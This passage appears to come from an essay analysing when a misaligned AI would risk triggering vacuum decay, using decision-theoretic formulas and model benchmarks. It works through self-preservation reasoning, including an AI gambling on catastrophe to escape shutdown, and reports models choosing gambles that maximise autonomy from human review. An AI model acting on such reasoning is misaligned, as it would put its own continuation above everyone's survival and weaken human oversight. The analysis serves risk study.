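An AI might also hope for something worth having inside the bubble. Coleman and De Luccia argued against this for a new vacuum with negative energy, because the space inside would collapse. *Crunch from AdS bubble collapse in unbounded potentials* (2024) treats that collapse as established. According to *Colliding with a Crunching Bubble*, the time until collapse is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the negative vacuum energy. If the new vacuum's energy were as far below zero as ours is above it, the interior could last about 17 billion years. In a Higgs decay, the energies are so large that it would last far less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. Seen from outside, the bubble would keep expanding despite the collapse inside, as *The cosmological Higgstory of the vacuum instability* (2015) explains.

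The collapse argument doesn't cover a new vacuum whose energy is zero or positive. *Revisiting Coleman-de Luccia transitions in the AdS regime using holography* (2021) notes that gravity does not greatly change such decays. If the energy is zero, the inside of the bubble becomes a universe that expands forever, according to *Cosmology and the S-matrix*. Such a universe could hold stars and galaxies. *Polarizing Bubble Collisions* (2010) describes models in which our own region of the universe lies inside a bubble that formed in an earlier false vacuum.

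Our vacuum has very little energy left to lose before it reaches zero. Ord gives the density of dark energy as about 7 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre. A decay to a vacuum with zero or positive energy could release no more than that, and a bubble that releases so little has to be enormous before it can grow. If the wall's energy is set by a scale of 1 MeV, which is typical of nuclear reactions and tiny by the standards of particle accelerators, the formula 2σ/ε gives a critical radius of about 1.4 million light years. That is more than ten times the width of the Milky Way. The formula ignores gravity, which matters at such sizes, but nobody could plausibly build a bubble that large. Much the same applies to a vacuum with slightly negative energy that would last for billions of years. Kashyap and colleagues leave out decays to zero or positive energy because they would happen extremely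 slowly.

A more exotic possibility is to use two bubbles. *Escaping the crunch* (2010) finds that a collision between two collapsing bubbles can create a lasting region of a third vacuum, so some of the interior might escape. This would require that a suitable third vacuum exists and that the AI knows about it beforehand. In *Heretics of the False Vacuum*, Banks instead takes the collapse to suggest that the whole picture of decay into a negative-energy vacuum is inconsistent. If so, the AI could not make a new home in such a vacuum, but there would also be no danger of falling into one.

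Even a habitable interior would help the AI only if something it valued could arise there. The bubble wall destroys atoms, so the AI couldn't move in, and a new vacuum might have no steel, sand or computers. The small chance that complex structure could arise there might matter to an AI that valued any such structure, but for most goals it adds almost nothing to s.

### Value in other universes

In some theories of the early universe, new regions never stop forming. *Eternal Inflation, Bubble Collisions, and the Disintegration of the Persistence of Memory* (2009) describes this picture, in which our universe would be one bubble in a false vacuum that expands faster than it decays. A commenter in the forum discussion *how vacuum decay would destroy the universe* concluded that vacuum decay need not limit total value, since inflation could go on creating disconnected regions.

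This gives an AI less comfort than it seems to. If its goal is to have as many paper clips as possible across all universes, the clips elsewhere will exist whether or not it runs the experiment. They add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel out, leaving the loss here as large as before. The AI would do best to be as careful as if no other universe existed. (If the total is infinite, adding up no longer works, and the AI needs some other way to compare its options.)

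An AI might have nothing to lose from vacuum decay if it only wants something to exist somewhere, and doesn't care how much of it there is or who makes it. For example, an AI that wanted there to be at least one perfect chess player might consider its goal already achieved in some other universe. It would then also have little reason to run dangerous experiments.

### Old and young AIs

An AI would have the most to fall back on if it were old and spread out, with goals that distant copies could pursue for it. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be cut off from everything else after about 150 billion years. A bubble released here after that could destroy at most 55 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach today. For an AI that had settled the others, s would be very close to 1, and it could accept a much higher probability of disaster at home than it could now. The benefits of a successful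 experiment would also be confined to the Local Group, because news of it couldn't get out either.

An AI that learned to trigger decay soon after leaving its home star would have little or nothing beyond a bubble's reach. Suppose it had taken 100,000 years to spread across the Milky Way, and had sent ships towards other galaxies at the start. By the formula above, s would be about 0.002%, and only if the ships travelled within one part in 170,000 of light speed. Ships travelling at 99.995% of light speed would all be caught. If the AI hadn't yet sent any ships, a bubble would destroy it and prevent it from ever founding other colonies.

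## How much risk would a well-informed AI accept?

An AI that would lose everything in a vacuum decay has a strong reason to avoid one, but it could still accept some risk of decay for a large enough gain. People have much the same reason to avoid car crashes, and most of them still drive because the trips are worth a small chance of dying.

### The acceptable risk

Suppose an AI is considering a single physics experiment and knows every relevant number. Its future without the experiment is worth V by its own goals. A successful experiment adds a gain G. With probability p, the experiment instead sets off vacuum decay, and the AI keeps only a share s of its future, worth sV. The AI maximises expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities.

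If it leaves the experiment alone, it gets V. If it goes ahead, its expected value is

(1 − p)(V + G) + psV.

Going ahead is better when

p < G / (G + (1 − s)V).

The right-hand side is the AI's acceptable risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still expects to gain. This risk depends only on the ratio of G to V, so an AI with 20 billion galaxies to lose would accept the same risk as an AI with one if the experiment would improve both futures by the same percentage.

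If s is zero, an experiment that makes the AI's future 1% better justifies a risk of just under 1%, and one that makes it twice as good justifies a risk of up to 50%.

New physics might make faster spaceships possible. The volume an AI can reach grows with the cube of its ships' speed. For an AI that values every galaxy equally, ships a third of a percent faster make the future 1% better, and ships 26% faster make it twice as good. Ord points out that ships at 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter that ships near light speed could. An AI with slow ships would therefore take great risks to get faster ones.

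### What a year's delay costs

An AI could often get the same result later through slower, safer research, so the risky experiment would only save time. Ord has estimated how much of the reachable universe is lost with each year of delay. In coordinates that expand with space, its radius is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. The reachable volume shrinks by three times that fraction, or roughly one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies a year.

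For an AI that wants to use as much of the universe as possible, G is one five-billionth of V if the experiment saves one year. If s is zero, the acceptable risk is about 2 in 10 billion. The table compares this with the other two gains and includes the surviving shares for an AI whose ships left home at almost light speed one billion or ten billion years before the experiment.

| What success would bring | Nothing survives | 16% survives | 83% survives |
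|---|---|---|---|
| One year saved | 2 in 10 billion | 2.4 in 10 billion | 12 in 10 billion |
| A future 1% better | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| A future twice as good | 50% | 54% | 85% |

A limit of 2 in 10 billion is hard to meet. The survey by Stone and colleagues implies a chance of roughly 10% that some technology could trigger decay. An AI that started from that figure would need less than a 1 in 500 million chance of being wrong that its own experiment was not such a trigger. Respondents thought that settling the question depends mainly on new theories beyond the Standard Model. Spending a hundred thousand years on that theoretical work would take up only 0.002% of the AI's future.

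Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, weighed speed against safety for humanity and reached a similar answer. He calculated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives, even if an average star could support only ten billion people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades wastes only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, whereas extinction wastes all of them. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

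At that exchange rate, the agent would accept a risk of no more than about one in a billion for each year saved. Ord's figures imply an even smaller acceptable risk, since the reachable universe takes 50 million years to shrink by 1%. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) also argues against a "desperate rush" into space, on the grounds that the relative loss is what matters. All these estimates assume that the agent cares as much about the distant future as about the near future.

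The small loss from waiting also matters for experiments with much larger gains. Suppose an experiment would double the value of the AI's future but has a 40% chance of destroying it. Because the risk is below 50%, the AI would rather run the experiment than never run it. But if a million years of further study would lower the risk by even 0.02 percentage points, the AI should study first, because it would lose only about 0.02% of its future by waiting. It should accept a 40% risk only when it has little hope of reducing it.

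### Repeating the gamble

An AI that has run out of ways to reduce the risk may face the same choice many times. For example, an experiment might have a 60% chance of doubling the value of the AI's future and a 40% chance of ending it. The AI accepts because the experiment raises the expected value of its future by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). If it survives, it has twice as much to lose but also twice as much to gain from another such experiment, so it accepts again.

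After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times what the AI began with. Its chance of still existing is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. All of the expected value comes from that 0.6%, where the future is worth 1,024 times as much as at the start. After twenty rounds, the expected value is 38 times the original, and the AI has about one chance in 27,000 of surviving. An expected-value maximiser has no reason, by its own standards, to stop at any point, even though continuing would almost certainly destroy it.

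Smaller gambles add up in the same way. An experiment with a 0.5% risk of destroying everything and a gain of 1% looks prudent on its own. If an AI runs a hundred of them, it raises its expected value by 64% but has a 39% chance of destroying everything along the way.

### Diminishing returns and ceilings

These results depend on an AI for which twice as much is always twice as good. An AI need not value galaxies that way, just as most people don't value money that way. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes systems that would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. For such an AI, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

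The formula for acceptable risk still applies if G and V measure how much the AI values the outcomes instead of how many galaxies it gets. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources. Doubling the resources then raises value by only 41%, and the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 29%. This AI would refuse the 60% gamble in the first round.

Diminishing returns alone do not prevent ruin through repeated gambles, however. If the same AI is offered a 25% risk for each doubling, it will accept every time, and after ten rounds its chance of survival is 5.6%.

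A ceiling does prevent this. Let B be the most value that any future could have for the AI, and suppose that nothing survives a decay. Whatever series of experiments the AI plans, it ends up either destroyed or with a future worth at most B. If its overall chance of survival is S, the plan is worth at most S × B. The plan can beat doing nothing only if S × B is greater than V, so the total risk, over all the experiments the AI will ever run, must stay below

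1 − V/B.

An AI that already has 99% of what it could ever want will accept a total risk of no more than 1%. An AI that has 10% might accept as much as 90%, so a ceiling on what an AI wants protects the universe only if the AI is already close to that ceiling.

Even an AI that values each additional galaxy as much as the last may accept only limited risk, because nothing travels faster than light. Once its ships travel at 99% of light speed, faster ships could add at most about 3% to the volume it can reach, so it would accept a total risk of no more than about 3% to develop them. A technologically mature AI is safer in this respect than a less advanced one, but it may also have more colonies that a decay could not reach, which raises the risk it would accept.

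### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much the shape of the value curve affects when people should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. A dangerous experiment involves the same kind of trade-off, since everyone dies if it goes wrong.

Jones used a standard curve from economics for the value of a year of life at consumption level c:

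u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The number γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which rises more and more slowly but without limit. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much a person consumes. Death has a utility of zero. Jones set ū so that a year of life for a typical American is worth six times what that person consumes in a year, which fits the value people in the United States currently place on avoiding death.

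In the first version of the model, using the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, in which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, for any of the three values of γ that Jones tried.

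In the second version, the only risk comes at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion γ | Total risk taken in the first version | One-time risk for 10% growth | One-time risk for infinite consumption | One-time risk for 10% growth and lives twice as long |
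|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the one-time risks) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% follows from the rule about ceilings. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7. Ordinary growth would bring later years closer to 7 anyway. Over the whole future, with Jones's discounting, people would get about 93% of the maximum without AI, so infinite consumption is worth a risk of about 7%. With γ at exactly 1, there is no maximum, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking.

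Longer lives sharply raise the acceptable risk because extra years do not have diminishing returns. An extra century of life makes up for a chance of losing the first one, and Jones describes the life gained and the life risked as in the same units. The equivalent for an AI would be an experiment that protected its future from some other danger. If the AI faced a 10% chance of destruction from another source, and the experiment would remove that danger, the AI would accept a risk of up to 10% from the experiment, however little it cared for extra galaxies.

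Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to people alive today, who will otherwise die of old age. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This doesn't reverse the 2003 argument, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside which timing would minimise the risk to humanity's whole future. An AI does not age, and a singleton would have few other dangers to escape, so it would seldom be in the patient's position.

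### Would an AI have diminishing returns?

Jones's cautious results depend on human preferences, which a misaligned AI might not share. In the first version of the model, an AI that wants paper clips and values each one equally would never choose to stop. For such an AI, continuing is worthwhile as long as growth exceeds the yearly risk, and in this version growth stays at 10% and the risk at 1%.

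A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* doubts that extra wealth would lose value in the same way even for digital humans, who could modify and copy themselves. Bostrom raised a similar doubt in 2003. Extra money does little for someone as rich as Bill Gates, but advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which may not become much less valuable as they grow. The commenter also objects that Jones leaves out the enormous future that extinction would destroy. Including that future would make a gamble less attractive, because the same gain would be smaller relative to what could be lost, whereas returns that don't diminish would make it more attractive.

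Training might determine how much risk an AI accepts. Forethought recommends training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, mainly so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky takeover attempt. The same training should make it less willing to risk vacuum decay. The effect would have to hold for stakes far beyond anything in training, though, and tests suggest that current models' attitudes to risk change with the stakes.

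*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. An expected-value maximiser should switch to the sure amount at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, which is cautious. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral because they offered only whole numbers of tokens. They suspect that newer models simply calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose whichever option is larger.

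Some caution returned at larger stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15%. The worst outcome of these gambles still paid half the average, so none of them came close to a risk of losing everything.

Another test offered models two options for the share of decisions they could make without human review: a fixed percentage, or a gamble with even odds of 80% or 10%. Offered a fixed 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45% and took it. Claude Opus 5 turned the gamble down even when the fixed share was only 14%, and wrote that expected autonomy was the wrong thing to optimise. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore doubt that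 models automatically become risk-neutral as they scale. They tested only even odds, and warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model would do as an agent. They left cases like a tiny chance of destroying everything for later work.

### What everyone else would lose

All the thresholds for an AI so far count only what the AI itself values. Other people, and any other beings within reach of the bubble, would lose their futures too. Let H be the value of what they would lose, on the same scale as V. If the experiment brings them nothing, the risk that would be acceptable when everyone's losses count is

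G / (G + (1 − s)V + H).

The jointly acceptable risk is lower than the AI's own acceptable risk whenever H is greater than zero. If everyone else together has as much at stake as the AI, an experiment that makes the AI's future 1% better is jointly worth a risk of 0.5%, while the AI would accept 1%. If they have nine times as much at stake, the joint figure falls to 0.1%. With those same stakes, an experiment that doubles the value of the AI's future is jointly worth a risk of 9%, while the AI would accept 50%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there is no agreed way to compare paper clips with human lives, but the AI's acceptable risk is higher either way.

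The AI makes no error in any of these cases. It knows p exactly and follows its own interests, much as a factory owner may know exactly what the factory's waste does to a river and still find it worth dumping. Better knowledge of physics would therefore not bring the risk it accepts into line with the joint formula. An AI that gave full weight to other people's losses would use that formula, but it would no longer be misaligned.

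Colonies beyond the bubble's reach widen the gap. If 83% of the AI's future would survive, it would accept a 5.6% risk for a gain of 1%. If everyone else lived on or near Earth, none of their future would survive. With H equal to V, the joint figure is about 0.85%, so the AI's limit is more than six times the joint figure, compared with twice when it has no colonies.

The gap would disappear if others gained in the same proportion as the AI. An experiment that doubled the value of everyone's future would justify a risk of up to 50% under both formulas. But a misaligned AI would have little reason to share the gains, and people may value them less. If Jones is right about human tastes, with γ at 2, people should refuse a risk above about 7% even for unlimited consumption.

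The size of H depends mainly on whether future generations count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value an existing life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. By the same measure, the 2 in 10 billion risk that an AI would accept to save a year costs each person 0.2 cents. Across eight billion people, that risk amounts to fewer than two expected deaths. But Bostrom conservatively estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, and the same risk to that future amounts to an expected loss of 20 trillion lives.

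One agent could impose that loss on all the others without asking them. *Destroying the universe* gives this as a reason against a fully laissez-faire approach to settling space, since any sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to destroy most of the value within reach.

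## What changes if the AI has a short time horizon?

An AI that accepts a risk of only 2 in 10 billion to save a year must care about the distant future as much as it cares about next year. Most people don't, and an AI might not either. Economists describe this impatience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later outcomes lose weight for an agent. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of what it would count for today. If r is 1%, a good year counts for 37% of its full value if it is a century away, and about 0.005% if it is a thousand years away.

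Vacuum decay would take away an AI's future, so an AI that gives the future little weight has little to lose.

### Discounting and the acceptable risk

Suppose that each coming year is worth the same amount v to an AI. Discounted and added up, an endless run of such years is worth v/r. At a rate of 1%, the AI's whole future is worth only as much as 100 years would be without discounting. Now suppose that an experiment pays one year's worth of value at once, and that nothing would survive a decay. The gain G is v and the future V is v/r, so the acceptable risk, G/(G + V), becomes

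r / (1 + r).

A discount rate of one in a billion would justify a risk of about one in a billion, a rate of 1% would justify about 1%, and a rate of 100% would justify 50%. Human discount rates fall between the last two. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an analysis of many experiments that puts adults' average rate at about 33% a year, which would justify a risk of 25%. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%, which would justify a risk of just under 5%.

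Impatience makes an AI reckless about only some experiments, because it also reduces the value the AI places on gains that arrive late. The table gives the acceptable risk for three kinds of gain.

| Yearly discount rate | One year's worth of value, paid at once | Every year 1% better, starting now | Every year twice as good, starting in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1% | 50% |
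| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 1% | effectively zero |

An experiment that makes every future year 1% better justifies the same risk of vacuum decay at any discount rate, because discounting shrinks the gain and the possible loss equally. A quick reward would tempt an impatient AI, but faster spaceships hardly would, because their benefits would come over billions of years.

An impatient AI is also less willing to study the danger first. Suppose an experiment would double the value of every later year but has a 40% chance of causing decay, and more research beforehand could remove that risk entirely. At an annual discount rate of one in a billion, the AI would wait up to 1.6 billion years for the research. At 1% it would wait up to about 160 years, and at 100% it would wait up to a little over two years.

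Distant colonies matter less to an impatient AI. Even with a billion-year head start on the bubble, the first ships would need almost 50 billion years to reach the galaxies that escape it. A discount rate of just one in a billion per year would reduce the value of those galaxies to almost nothing. The AI would then be about as careful as one with no colonies beyond the bubble's reach.

### Caring only about the current task

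In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that designers deliberately make such systems impatient by using a discount factor, a number that gives each future step less weight than the one before. With a factor of 0.99 and one step per second, a constant reward lasting forever counts as much as about 100 seconds of undiscounted reward. The trained system may not be as impatient as the discount factor implies.

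Training can also divide time into episodes, such as single games or tasks, and reward the system only for what happens within each one. An AI that came to care only about its current episode would place no value on anything after it, instead of valuing later events gradually less. If N equally valuable steps remain and a successful experiment immediately adds the value of one more, the AI would accept a risk of up to 1/(N + 1). That is 1% with 99 steps left and 50% with one step left. With no steps left, the AI has nothing to lose and would accept any risk.

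The bubble's travel time could remove the restraint even earlier. Suppose an AI receives its reward for sending equipment to a laboratory ten light years away, and its episode ends within a year. A bubble that formed at the laboratory could not reach the AI before the episode ended, so the AI would have no selfish reason to care whether the equipment was safe.

Thorstad's Dreamland example calls into question the tendency of agents to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) works out how patience affects that tendency. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and represents patience by a discount factor. The factor runs from 0, for an agent that looks only at the next state, to 1, for an agent that cares only about its average reward over the long run.

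For the fully patient agent, they proved that most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown when other lasting states are available. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

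Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor, but only when the futures open after one choice include a copy of the futures open after the other. They describe this condition as hard to satisfy. They conjecture, but did not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 also tend to gather resources.

In a small example, a patient agent chooses shutdown less often than a short-sighted one. The agent can shut down for good, or move to a junction that leads to nine places where it could stay forever. The reward for each of these states is drawn independently from the same distribution. A fully patient agent compares shutdown with the nine permanent places, so it chooses shutdown one time in ten. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares shutdown with the junction, so it chooses shutdown half the time.

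Vacuum decay resembles the "game over" state, so the theorem supports the idea that a patient AI would avoid entering it deliberately. The theorem gives less guidance about experiments with a small chance of decay, partly because irregular randomness can break the symmetry the theorem relies on. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, so counting shuffled versions of those values is little help in predicting what a particular AI would do.

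### Expecting to be replaced or shut down

An AI with no built-in impatience might still act impatiently if it expected to be gone soon. Growiec and Prettner showed how this works for people. If a person faces a constant chance m of dying each year, and humanity faces a constant chance M of extinction, the person's chance of being alive after t years is ((1 − m)(1 − M))ᵗ. A selfish person weights each future year by this chance, and so discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M, even if they value every year of life equally.

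An AI that faces a constant yearly chance h of shutdown would accept a risk of vacuum decay of up to h in exchange for one year's worth of value. If it expects a 10% chance of shutdown each year, for example, it would accept a risk of up to 10%. Its restraint weakens as shutdown becomes more likely, but disappears only when shutdown is certain.

The effect also depends on the AI's successors. People who care about their children can partly make up for their own deaths by having them. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a family that stays the same size has a discount rate of just M, the extinction risk. Similarly, an AI that expects to be replaced every year still has the whole future at stake if its successors would pursue the same goals. An AI that expects a successor with different goals, or that wants to do the work itself, cannot make up for its replacement in this way.

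Nobody can hedge against extinction, because it removes the successors too. Growiec and Prettner therefore find that, paradoxically, people who come to think extinction is likelier become more impatient and have less incentive to invest in preventing it. The same could happen to rival AIs. If each believed that the other had a 20% chance per year of setting off a decay, each would accept a 20% risk of setting one off itself in exchange for one year's worth of value, which would confirm the other's belief.

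### Why mortal people might accept a high risk

Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence with risky surgery, from his 2026 paper on its timing, rests on a simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds, Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x that everyone dies, raises their life expectancy if

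(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is lower if the benefits are smaller. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, it would be 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make superintelligence safer, though about 170,000 people die every day. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, then by his formula people should wait about seven years, until it is about 10%.

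Adding a 3% discount rate lowers the 97% limit to 44%, because most of the extra life comes centuries from now. It also slightly lengthens the best wait before launch. But if superintelligence would also make life much better, that improvement would begin at once, so a high enough discount rate can favour launching earlier. The effect of discounting on physics experiments also depends on when the gain arrives.

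The people in this model accept a high risk because they want to survive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the same trade-off, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An AI could reason the same way. Suppose it faces a 10% chance of shutdown each year and believes that an experiment would give it enough power to cut that chance to 0.1%. If it values only its own continued running, it should accept up to a 99% risk of vacuum decay. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to want an early launch. Similarly, the AI closest to being replaced would have the most reason to gamble.

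In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. One reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one. This reply addresses concern for family better than it addresses the wish for the world to continue, which doesn't depend on anybody's life expectancy. The same wish in an AI would restore much of the restraint that a short time horizon removes.

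Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of people killed, instead of the chance that everyone dies. A critic pointed out that the rule would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find abhorrent. This is a weakness of adding up life-years across people. The objection has less force against a selfish AI, which by its own standards would be gambling only with its own future.

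In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the paper's broader message, which he reads as an argument for speeding up AI. He calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

### Goals that can be completed

Bostrom also discusses the idea that once someone has had about seventy good years, more years add little. He rejects this view for people, arguing that old age might seem unattractive only because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. But an AI's goal could work this way.

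Suppose an AI wants only to prove a particular theorem, and has proved it. A later vacuum decay would not undo that achievement, so the AI has nothing to lose from a dangerous experiment. It also has nothing to gain, so it is indifferent to the danger. Any remaining preference, however weak, could then determine what it does. If the AI were also slightly curious about the result of one experiment, and cared about nothing afterwards, it would accept almost any risk to see that result.

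Until the proof is finished, the AI has a reason to avoid vacuum decay, which would stop it from finishing. If it has a 95% chance of finishing without the experiment, and would certainly finish if the experiment worked, it should accept at most a 5% risk of vacuum decay. The AI becomes more cautious as its chance of finishing without the experiment rises, but it loses this reason for caution once the proof is finished.

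Some goals need constant upkeep. An AI that wants a monument to stand for as long as possible never finishes, so it stays careful for as long as the monument can stand. Whether an AI with a limited goal stays careful therefore depends on whether vacuum decay could undo what it has achieved.

### How patient are today's models?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a test in which language models chose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay t counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, where k is a constant. People tend to discount in much the same way. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so very distant rewards keep more weight than they would at a constant discount rate. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones, but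 the test excluded models whose choices were inconsistent.

Models also seem to be more patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of the discount rate k three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. A dollar a year away is worth 17 cents now at the human rate and roughly 39 to 63 cents at the models' rates.

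This is still not nearly patient enough to make an AI careful with the vacuum. If the most patient model's curve held for a billion years, that whole future would be worth only about 35 years at full value. A risk of about 3% would then be acceptable in exchange for one year's worth of value immediately, compared with about 18% on the human curve. Nobody has tested whether the curves hold beyond a few years, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict what a model would do.

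Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its mind as a reward gets closer. In the same model, an agent planning an experiment ten years ahead would accept a risk of at most about 0.5%, but on the day of the experiment it would accept up to 3%. An AI with such preferences might sincerely plan to be careful and then abandon the plan.

Other tests raise doubts about whether these preferences are stable. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not follow the expected pattern when choosing between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger one about half the time. Of the 30 models tested, only leading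 commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

More capable models seem more consistent. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and found that newer ones generally made more coherent choices. The results of the patience test changed little across 36 different wordings.

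Consistent answers about money may still be weak evidence of an AI's own goals. A model choosing between payments might be reasoning about interest rates, or about what a typical person would want. Training or direct intervention could also change its patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and multiplied its odds of favouring long-term answers over short-term ones by about 3.4.

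### Could an impatient AI gain from starting a decay?

A participant in an online discussion suggested a way for an impatient AI to benefit from vacuum decay. Suppose the AI wants to use resources quickly, while its rivals want to use them slowly. If it starts a decay in the middle of its own territory, the outer parts will survive only until the bubble arrives. The impatient AI would have time to use the resources there, but its rivals would get little value from them in that time, so they may stop fighting over that territory.

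Patient rivals might outlast or restrain an AI with a short time horizon. An agent that saves and invests should end up with more resources than one that spends everything quickly. The patient agent also has more to lose from vacuum decay. An AI with an annual discount rate of one in a billion values the future a billion times as highly, relative to a single year, as an AI with a rate of 100%. The patient AI could offer the impatient one several years' worth of resources not to trigger vacuum decay, and both would benefit, though this might encourage others to make the same threat.

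Once an impatient AI can trigger vacuum decay, its patient rivals cannot simply outlast it, because the bubble would destroy them too. They would have to restrain it beforehand. This may be easier than it sounds, because a trigger probably requires vast resources, and an impatient AI has little reason to gather them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents might accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted agents accumulate power that lasts. An AI with a discount rate of 1% might settle nearby stars, but it would give almost no weight to anything more than a few thousand light years away. That range covers only a small part of the Milky Way, and a trigger might be hard to build even with a whole galaxy's resources.

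An impatient AI could still be dangerous if it did not have to build the trigger itself. It might take over a machine that a more patient civilisation had built, or become impatient only after it had spread across a galaxy, for instance because it was losing a war.

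## Could the AI misjudge the danger?

An AI's limit on acceptable risk protects others only if the AI estimates the risk roughly correctly. If it would accept a 1% chance of vacuum decay and believes an experiment carries a 0.1% chance, it will go ahead even if the true chance is 30%. A selfish AI has a strong motive to get the number right, but it can't learn from failures, which is the most common way to correct a bad estimate.

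A vacuum decay would leave nobody nearby to learn from it, whereas engineers can study collapsed bridges and drivers become more careful after a near miss. An AI can't learn from other people's failures either. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the bubble travels so fast that we would see it destroy other objects only at the moment it destroyed us. Any record of dangerous experiments that an AI can read will therefore contain only those that didn't trigger a decay.

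### How survival makes an ideal learner bolder

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out how such a one-sided record affects a perfect learner. They studied AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that Hutter proposed earlier. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. In each round, it takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. After each percept, it shifts weight towards the worlds that made that percept likely, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

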